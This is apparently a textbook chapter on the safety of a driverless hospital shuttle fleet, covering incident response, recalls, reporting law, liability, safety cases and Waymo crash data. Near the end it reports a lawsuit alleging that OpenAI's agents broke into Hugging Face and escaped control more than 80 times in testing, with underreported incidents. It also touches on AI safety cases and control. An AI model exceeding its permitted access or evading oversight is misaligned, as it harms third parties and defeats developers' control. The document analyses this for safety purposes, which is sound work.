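Even if the shuttles meet the operator's limit of one serious injury in 20 years, they have a 39 percent chance of seriously injuring somebody in their first ten years. Anyone who defines safety as tolerable risk has accepted that this may happen, so the operator should decide beforehand what to do when it does. A plan also protects people who have not been hurt yet, because all fifty shuttles run the same software, and whatever made one hit a patient could make another do the same an hour later.

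### One fault in fifty shuttles

Suppose the operator sends out an update that makes both detection systems ignore objects that barely move, to cut false alarms. The shuttles then miss people a hundred times as often, mostly patients who walk very slowly. Before the update, with the existing precautions in place, missed pedestrians were expected to cause about 0.027 serious injuries a year across the fleet. The update raises this to 2.7, or about one every 19 weeks.

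An operator who waits for a serious injury could therefore take months to detect the fault. But in the earlier estimates, a shuttle hits one in ten of the people it overlooks, and at half speed one collision in 20 causes a serious injury. That makes 200 overlooked people for every serious injury, so the fleet now overlooks one or two people a day and hits about one a week. The driving software cannot report people it ignored, but they still appear in the recordings. A separate program could search the recordings every night for anyone who came too close to a shuttle.

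Once a shuttle has hit somebody, the control centre has to help that person and contain the fault at the same time. It sends a medical team, keeps the shuttle still until someone has looked underneath, and stops the other 49 from doing the same thing. The medical team needs to learn beforehand how to switch off the motor and lift the vehicle, because this is hard to learn while a patient is trapped.

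The operator then has to report the accident and find its cause. Both depend on evidence, so the control centre should save the recordings and a copy of the software before anyone installs a new version. The next steps are to correct the fleet and compensate the patient.

### Stopping, restricting or updating

The operator can contain the fault by stopping every shuttle, but passengers then have to travel another way. Suppose 500 frail passengers a day would walk instead, and one such walk in 100,000 ends in a serious fall. The operator could instead close only the roads near the clinics. If the engineers are right about the fault, this removes 80 percent of the danger and leaves only 100 of the frail passengers without a ride.

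| Response | Serious injuries a day from the fault | From falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.0075 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| Stop every shuttle | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Close the roads near the clinics | 0.0015 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |

Closing the roads looks best only if the engineers understand the fault. If the closed roads account for only 20 percent of the danger, the total is 0.007, worse than stopping. If the fault is ten times as bad as they think, the total is 0.016, more than three times the figure for stopping. On the first day they don't know the closed roads' share of the danger or how bad the fault is, so they should probably stop the fleet and reopen roads as they learn more. The shuttles should first drive slowly to the nearest lay-by, or one may block the emergency entrance.

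Neither measure repairs the software. The quickest repair is to go back to the previous version, but that also brings back any security flaw the update fixed. A new version needs testing and may contain a new fault. If the operator installs it on five shuttles a day to limit the damage from such a fault, updating the whole fleet takes ten days.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has had trouble with restrictions. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), one of its empty cars detected possibly impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could run if fast roads were likely to flood. It was still developing the final repair when an empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that the flooding had come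 before any flash flood advisory. It then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports. (The fifth city, San Antonio, had been without service since late April, after a flood swept one of the cars into a creek.)

A company can also lift a restriction too early. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how the company restricted motorway driving until it had improved the way it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction near San Francisco. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to motorways on 25 June. Waymo seems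 to have used the first restriction to fix how its cars handled planned closures in Phoenix, but not the wider problem of recognising construction zones.

### The Cruise dragging

The robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, and the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

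Cruise's planned remedy was to pull over, and doing so made the injury worse. The company also left the dragging out of two reports to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, according to the agency. NHTSA discovered the omission when it watched video it had requested from Cruise (SFist, 2024). The first report to mention the dragging came a month after the crash, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $1.5M for Failing to Report Crash Details*.

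The omission mattered for everyone near Cruise's other cars. A regulator who hears only that a robotaxi braked and could not avoid a pedestrian has little reason to worry about the rest of the fleet, or to ask whether other cars would drive off with a pedestrian underneath, as this one did. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide more than three weeks after the crash, and only after California's regulators had called its cars a danger to the public.

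Cruise then had to work out a repair. It recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024), and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis that December, before the driverless service had resumed, so the update was never tested in that service. Stopping the fleet kept driverless Cruise cars from dragging anyone else, but the company chose to do so only after regulators stepped in.

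### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to the interaction of two features, neither of which caused the problem alone. The cars already had software to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and drove it forward.

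Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the fault on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a repair ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the cars in stages from 5 to 17 November. Waymo had this remedy ready, and it was fast by the standards of ordinary car repairs, but 56 days passed between the first known case and the last update. All 12 police citations that Waymo linked to the fault fell within that period, though no car hit anyone.

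The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by late November, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked the company whether it had complied and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service, saying that its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

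NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes another violation, in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a comparison with human drivers would hardly have counted against Waymo. This is an argument for Koopman and Widen's constraints, because a rule that forbids passing the bus does count the incident against the company.

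The update may well have removed the fault Waymo found, but a child crossing in front of the bus is in the same danger whether the car moves because of a bad prediction or a wrong answer from Michigan. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the repair complete. Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, though police do not see every violation.

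Waymo should probably have accepted the district's request. Staying away from school buses for a few hours a day would have cost it some fares, but it would have protected children from failures whose causes nobody had identified yet.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). At about 5 p.m. the requests began to pile up, and cars waited at junctions for an answer.

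The hospital's control centre could run into the same problem. Suppose it has two assistants who each need 30 seconds to answer a request. If all fifty shuttles request help at once, the last one waits twelve and a half minutes for an answer. The assistants are therefore a good precaution when one shuttle has a problem, but not when the same problem affects the whole fleet.

Waymo suspended its service shortly before 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over so it could return them to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. City officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes each (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Together, the stoppages lasted at least 53 hours. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two of them, according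 to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Remote assistance was ready but failed under the load. Waymo seems to have improvised much of the rest, since it promised afterwards to improve its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews. Recalling the fleet eventually cleared the streets, but too late for the ambulance. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company's representative told state officials in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number" of cases. The representative cited trade secrets in declining to say how many cars had stalled, although the city needed that number to plan for the next blackout.

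Waymo also promised an update that would let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests for human help would shorten the queue, but the cars send those requests because the software is unsure. An update that only reduced the requests could replace stranded cars with collisions, so it also has to make the software better at judging dark junctions. The January school bus incident showed that referring a decision to a person doesn't guarantee safety either.

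In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, which could knock out the power, the phone network and some of the roads at once. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, wants companies to consult it on their emergency plans, disclose where and for how long their cars get stuck, and take part in joint exercises. It also wants the requirements to grow with the fleet, which is sensible because tow trucks can deal with ten stranded cars, but a thousand could close a city centre.

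### Deadlines for reporting and repair

Several laws now set deadlines for telling the authorities that something has gone wrong.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles | Serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or involve a pedestrian | Five days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | First warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report later |
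| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with the most advanced AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents with such models | 72 hours |

At the time of the Cruise crash, the American order gave companies one day to report a serious crash, according to the American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024). An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended this to five days. The extra time may produce fuller reports, but a fault shared by fifty vehicles can do a lot of harm in that time.

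The order also covers only crashes, so companies do not have to report a robotaxi that passes a school bus without touching anyone or blocks an ambulance. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). For the shuttles, the order would produce reports of about one collision a week from the faulty update, but none of the near misses that could have revealed the fault sooner.

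American law also requires manufacturers to repair safety defects free of charge. When a company owns its whole fleet and updates it over the air, the cars do not return to a workshop for a recall, and the recall might begin only after the repair is finished. But the recall still puts the company's account of the defect on record, and NHTSA can later check whether the repair worked, as it is now doing with Waymo.

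The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act exempts road vehicles covered by the EU's approval rules, so it would not cover the shuttles, but it would probably cover software that the manufacturer sells for the control centre. If somebody used a flaw in that software to forge the stop command, the manufacturer would have to send its first warning within a day of finding out.

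SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53 but kept the shorter reporting deadline. What companies have to report depends on a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, for example, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody would have to qualify in some other way, such as by deceiving its developer in a way that points to a catastrophic risk. Like the crash order, this definition can miss incidents that hurt nobody, which are the ones a regulator could learn from before harm occurs.

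### Who pays

In most of Europe, the injured patient would first claim from the vehicle's insurer. Under German law, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries it causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong, and must insure against this liability. Under British law, the insurer likewise pays the victim of a self-driving car first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The patient does not have to identify the faulty code. The insurer may then claim against the manufacturer. A new EU directive makes this easier for products sold after 9 December 2026, because it treats software as a product and covers defects introduced by the manufacturer's own updates.

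Insurance turns a rare large cost into a regular small one. If a serious injury costs 250,000 euros, a fleet that just meets its limit costs an average of 12,500 euros a year, which any hospital can afford. But a faulty update that injures fifty people costs 12.5 million euros at once, a thousand times that yearly average. An insurer can absorb this if it covers many fleets whose accidents happen at different times. But if a hundred hospitals install the same faulty update on the same night, the bill could reach 1.25 billion euros. Insurers therefore have good reason to charge less to an operator that updates five shuttles at a time.

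Payment also gives the operator a reason to prevent injuries, and it moves some of the cost from the patient to those who profit from the shuttles. But it does not by itself make the risk fair. Hansson's questions about who imposes a risk, who agreed to it and who benefits all concern the time before the accident. Paying a patient afterwards does not mean the patient agreed to share the road with shuttles, and no sum will give an 85-year-old a working hip again. Payment also goes only to the injured, although everyone who crosses the road bears the risk.

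Some of those harmed would receive nothing, because deaths from delayed ambulances would be hidden in the hospital's statistics and the families could not prove a claim. People injured by the shuttles are owed compensation, but it cannot make up for an unfair limit, so the hospital has to address fairness when it sets the limit.

The question of cost arises on a larger scale in a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI learned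 of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If so, OpenAI failed at the first step, detection.

No court has tested any of this. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. The reply could be true and still not answer the charge, because the harm is easier to foresee if every lab knew of the problem.

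Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The penalties could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation, and orders to change how OpenAI tests its models could also cost the company far more than $400,000.

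If courts accept arguments from foreseeability, companies may be tempted not to record hazards, since a hazard list is proof that somebody foresaw the harm. A court can remove this temptation by asking what a competent analyst would have foreseen, regardless of what the company recorded. The shuttles' operator could not then defend the faulty update by saying that slow walkers were missing from its list, because anyone who had watched the campus for a morning would have included them.

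## Showing that the remaining risk is low enough

With the precautions in place, the engineers estimate that each shuttle will cause about 0.0007 serious injuries a year, which is within the operator's limit of 0.001. The hospital should not accept this estimate on trust, because the operator wants its shuttles on the road and several of the underlying figures are guesses. The operator therefore sets out its reasons in a safety case, which people outside the company can check.

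### Claims, evidence and doubts

Engineers begin a safety case with the claim they want to establish, then list what it depends on. In an example from KAN, the German occupational safety body, an electrical product is safe only if the electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. The engineers continue until they reach claims they can support directly with documents or test results. They also write down the assumptions that some steps rely on, such as that users have experience with the product.

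The main claim for the shuttles is that they cause at most 0.001 serious injuries per shuttle per year on this campus. It depends on four smaller claims:

| Source of serious injuries | At most, per shuttle per year | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 0.00055 | Tests of both detection systems, braking trials at half speed | More than 10 percent of misses may have causes that defeat both systems |
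| Bus-queue accidents | 0.00005 | The lane now runs on the other side of the building | Roadworks may send shuttles back past the queue |
| Faulty updates | 0.0001 | Records show that the operator updates five shuttles at a time | Some faults may take months to show |
| Everything else | 0.0003 | Hazard analyses, the log of unusual events | About one unusual event in 400 is both new and dangerous |

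The four figures add up to 0.001, so the main claim is true if all four smaller claims are. Engineers call a recorded doubt a *defeater* because it would defeat the argument if it were justified. They have to answer each defeater with evidence or explain why they accept it.

The first doubt is hard to resolve, even with a full year of data. Suppose the original detection system misses 50 people in a year of fleet operation, and in five of those cases the same cause makes the thermal camera miss them too. The best estimate of the share of misses common to both systems is then 10 percent, as the engineers assumed, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 22 percent, and a share of 20 percent would put the fleet over its limit.

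The last claim is the weakest, and a safety case would look stronger without it. The operator could present three well-supported figures that add up to 0.0007 and leave out the risk of accidents that nobody has foreseen.

Some risk limits need their own claims in the safety case. The fleet still exceeds the hospital's limit for patients with walking aids, so the engineers can't finish the case until they change something.

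KAN describes a proposal from ExamAI, a German research project, for a safety case with two independent lines of argument. The first is that the engineers have chosen the most effective precautions and reduced the risk as far as practicable. The second is quantitative evidence that this reduction is sufficient. The hospital should ask for both, because risk reduced as far as practicable may still be too high, and the quantitative evidence may contain mistakes that good engineering would have made less harmful.

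The engineers also have to decide how far to rely on components that learn from data. At one end of the spectrum Bloomfield and Rushby describe, the safety case depends entirely on simpler systems that guard the learned components. At the other end, it relies on the learned components themselves because of how developers trained and tested them. They prefer the first approach but concede that a guard on a vehicle often needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings. The shuttles' case falls in between because their simple safety layer covers only some of the dangers.

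### Sixty years without an injury

If the operator relied on driving alone instead of a safety argument, it would need 3,000 shuttle-years without a serious injury to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is at most 0.001 per shuttle-year. This figure comes from the rule of three and amounts to 60 years for the fleet. Even if the shuttles were exactly as safe as the engineers estimate, they would have only a 12 percent chance of completing those years without a serious injury.

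The engineers can get an answer in 18 months instead of 60 years by counting the pedestrians the shuttles overlook. They estimate that the shuttles overlook about 200 pedestrians for every serious injury, and they expect about eight overlooked pedestrians in the fleet's first 18 months. If they find that many, they can be 95 percent confident that overlooked pedestrians account for fewer than 0.00096 serious injuries per shuttle per year. That leaves hardly any room within the risk limit for other accidents.

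The shortcut depends on the figure of 200, which comes partly from studies of how well healthy adults step out of the way. If the hospital's patients are hit twice as often, the same record supports only the claim that the rate is below about 0.0019. The shortcut also works only if the nightly search of the recordings finds the people the driving software missed.

Component tests are even faster. To check whether the brakes fall short on the wet ramp less than once in 100 stops, engineers need about 300 successful stops in a row, which they can do in a few days.

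A simulator is useful for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage, such as a patient stepping out from behind a van at dusk. Waymo reports that its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids certain human mistakes, but poor evidence about mistakes that only software makes, because humans had caused all the crashes in the sample.

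The operator can then release the shuttles in stages. Suppose only five run for the first three months. If the thermal camera is useless, the shuttles have a 71 percent chance of missing at least one person in that time, compared with 13 percent if it works as estimated. Even with a useless camera, the expected number of serious injuries from missed pedestrians is only about 0.006. The operator would therefore have a reasonable chance of discovering the problem before anyone was hurt.

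After release, the engineers monitor *safety performance indicators*, which UL 4600 requires. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim is probably false. The engineers expect the fleet to overlook about five people a year, so they might set the threshold at three in one month. Chance alone would trigger it about once in seven or eight years, while the faulty update that made the shuttles overlook a hundred times as many people would trigger it in about two days.

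Engineers can monitor assumptions in the same way, and KAN suggests building such checks into the system's software. If a rehabilitation clinic opened on the campus and the share of pedestrians with walking aids rose from 10 to 20 percent, the expected injuries from missed pedestrians would nearly double, even though the shuttles had not changed.

### Waymo's crash record

The strongest operating record for driverless vehicles is Waymo's. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo. The company compares their crashes with what it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places:

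| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% | 77–86% |

The counts follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. They are somewhat too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human figures, and a bias in the comparison could matter more than chance.

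The human figures come from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out motorways, where Waymo has driven little, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. All crashes count, whoever was at fault.

Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone claims an injury, but police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

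The reduction varies widely by crash type. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15. The figures for crashes that injured pedestrians are 93 and 7, and for cyclists 65 and 9. For rear-end crashes they are 169 and 88, a much smaller reduction, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether each version is safe enough before releasing it. Afterwards, it uses the crash record to check whether that process worked, but it doesn't claim that these figures show its cars are safe enough. Making the judgement before release seems right, since crash data arrives too late to protect the people involved in those crashes.

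### Outside checks on the comparison

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies. For each crash, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent. Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

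Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent).

This nearly matches Waymo's own figure for injuries, even though Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human total, while Teoh and colleagues remove minor crashes from Waymo's. Partly as a result, the human and Waymo injury rates are both about 2.5 times as high in Waymo's analysis, so the ratio between them hardly changes. If either method had seriously distorted the comparison, the two results would probably have differed more.

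The IIHS study also found that results varied widely by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to new cities or other companies.

They also had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, because no national rule requires companies to report it. Other companies publish little or none, so nobody can do the same calculation for them. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and criticises the federal data collection system.

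Comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate avoids the need for the missing mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to the US road safety agency. If junction crashes fall more steeply than crashes in general, they should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. The mix is consistent with Waymo's figures, but it can't show whether crashes have become less frequent overall, because it would stay the same even if a company's crashes of every type doubled.

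### What the critics say

Zipper (2026) interviewed several researchers who were not convinced, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo controls which data it shares, and that its cars drive mostly on slow urban streets. Waymo replied that it publishes data on its crashes and where they happen. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the same university, is more positive, and says in a statement published by Waymo (2026) that the cars now cover enough miles for direct comparisons with human drivers.

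Liu's point about slow streets is partly right. Leaving out motorways still leaves some fast roads, and in the IIHS study nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has mileage figures broken down by speed limit, so researchers can't calculate how much of the difference in crash rates this explains. Waymo's weighting by district should account for some of it.

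Koopman objects that the cars are often empty. A robotaxi that carries one passenger half the time and is otherwise empty holds, on average, a third as many people as a taxi with a driver and the same passengers, so there are fewer people to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty seats can't explain the fall in airbag crashes, though they probably explain part of the fall in injuries.

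Koopman also told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update. Waymo pools all its versions because smaller samples give less certain results, but its fleet is now large enough that it could check each version separately for serious injuries, though not for deaths. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so a version that lasted three months would cover about 52 million. Human drivers would have about 11 crashes with serious injuries over that distance, and a version no safer than they are would have three or fewer in only about one of 190 such periods. The hospital's fleet is much too small to check each version this way.

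Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, criticises companies for claiming their cars are safe without describing how much help the cars get from remote staff. The crash record measures the cars and the staff together. It is still a fair record of the service, but it may no longer apply if the fleet grows faster than the staff, or when a blackout leaves every car needing help at once.

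It also matters which human drivers an autonomous car is compared with. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than the average driver's does not make a car "safe", and Britain's draft standard would require more than that. Waymo compares its software in simulations with a model of an attentive, sober driver, but no one can calculate a real crash rate for such drivers without knowing how many miles they drive.

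### Why the data cannot settle deaths

By January 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that Waymo's rate is higher.

The calculation is correct, but it rests on only two deaths, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a seventh of the American average to four and a half times that average. Raifman and Waymo both agree that the company's cars have not driven far enough for clear conclusions.

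In June 2026 Waymo's total mileage was close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's test, but the test requires that there be no deaths. Since there have been deaths, a clear answer will take more miles. Koopman estimates around 2 billion, according to Zipper. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need more than eight years to reach that total.

Small numbers were also a problem in New York. Researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, rejects this claim and describes a crash that makes up a third of the evidence. A Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco. The collision killed someone in one of the cars, which then bumped an empty Waymo.

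Miller is right that this crash is not evidence about Waymo's driving. But Waymo's own comparison also counts crashes regardless of fault, and it would be unfair to exclude blameless crashes from only one side. The bigger problem is that three crashes are too few. With so few, a ratio of 1.5 is compatible with Waymo's rate being a third of the ride-hail drivers' rate or more than four times as high. Comparing robotaxis with the professional drivers they would replace still makes sense, but Waymo says the public data needed for this are lacking.

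Even a low rate per mile does not guarantee fewer injuries overall, because robotaxis may add traffic. Waymo says it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes, but this does not follow from its figures. If its cars have 18 percent of the human rate of injury crashes, each mile they drive reduces total injury crashes only if it replaces more than 0.18 miles of human driving. A ride that replaces a passenger's own drive easily meets this condition, even counting the empty miles between trips, but one that replaces a train trip adds to the total.

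The data strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate. They do not yet support any claim about deaths alone, and they leave out harm without a crash, such as delays to ambulances. For the hospital, they show that a driverless fleet can achieve a low injury rate, but not how safe different software would be on a campus full of patients.

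### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can be worse than useless if people write it to confirm what they already believe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for it with the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

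The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government, and his *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger, and that the Nimrod's was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, and most people involved assumed that they were safe anyway. BAE Systems presented the work as complete although it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified.

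Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook or explain away the rest. She argued that the usual form of a safety case encourages this confirmation bias, and that analysts should instead try to show that the system is *unsafe*, as they do in a hazard analysis.

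Independent review, the usual answer to this problem, may not be enough. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which was supposed to check BAE Systems' work. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported signing off the project without properly checking the work. A reviewer who gains nothing by finding a mistake may not look very hard, so the hospital could choose the reviewer itself and pay a bonus for every serious flaw the reviewer finds.

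Another reply is to record objections, as in the last column of the shuttles' table. This follows some of Leveson's advice, since someone has to think of ways each claim could be false. But BAE Systems' records also listed the open hazards, and the people who accepted the work still didn't know how many there were. The number of unanswered doubts should therefore be on the first page, where the hospital's managers will see it.

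Conservative statistics offer a more mechanical protection. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues proposed in 2011 that assessors who are fairly confident of a low failure rate should assume the worst about the remaining doubt. The shuttles' known hazards cause an estimated 0.0007 serious injuries per shuttle per year with the precautions and 0.026 without them. If there is a 1.2 percent chance that the precautions do not work at all, the expected rate is

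0.988 × 0.0007 + 0.012 × 0.026 ≈ 0.001

and the whole allowance for unlisted accidents is gone. The engineers must therefore be about 99 percent sure of their argument for the fleet to meet its limit. An optimistic author can still exaggerate that confidence, but the exaggeration is now a single number that a reviewer can challenge.

Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, having the organisation that operates the equipment write them, and renaming them "risk cases". The new name would at least remind authors to look for risks.

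There is very little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson complained that most papers on safety cases explained how to write one or gave the author's opinion, without testing whether the method worked. In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues found logical fallacies in real safety arguments, but a flawed argument may still have led to useful design changes. A direct test would be very difficult. If safety cases halved the rate of serious accidents from one in 100 system-years to one in 200, researchers would need more than 4,000 system-years with safety cases, and as many without, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

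Leveson seems right about the bias, but banning safety cases might not remove it. Engineers who are convinced that an aircraft is safe can also fill in a hazard table carelessly. The best reason to keep the safety case is that it turns general confidence into specific claims that an indicator can show to be false.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI models can't list everything people will do with a model, so they have to argue for its safety differently. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards will prevent it from doing so. If neither is true, the developer can argue that the model will behave well even though it could do harm, or rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

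Inability is the easiest argument to test, but a test can prove less than it seems to. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 300 attempts, its success rate is probably below 1 percent, but if 10,000 people then try the same thing, as many as 100 could still succeed. Some of them may also prompt the model more effectively than the testers did. As models become more capable, developers can no longer make this argument and have to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

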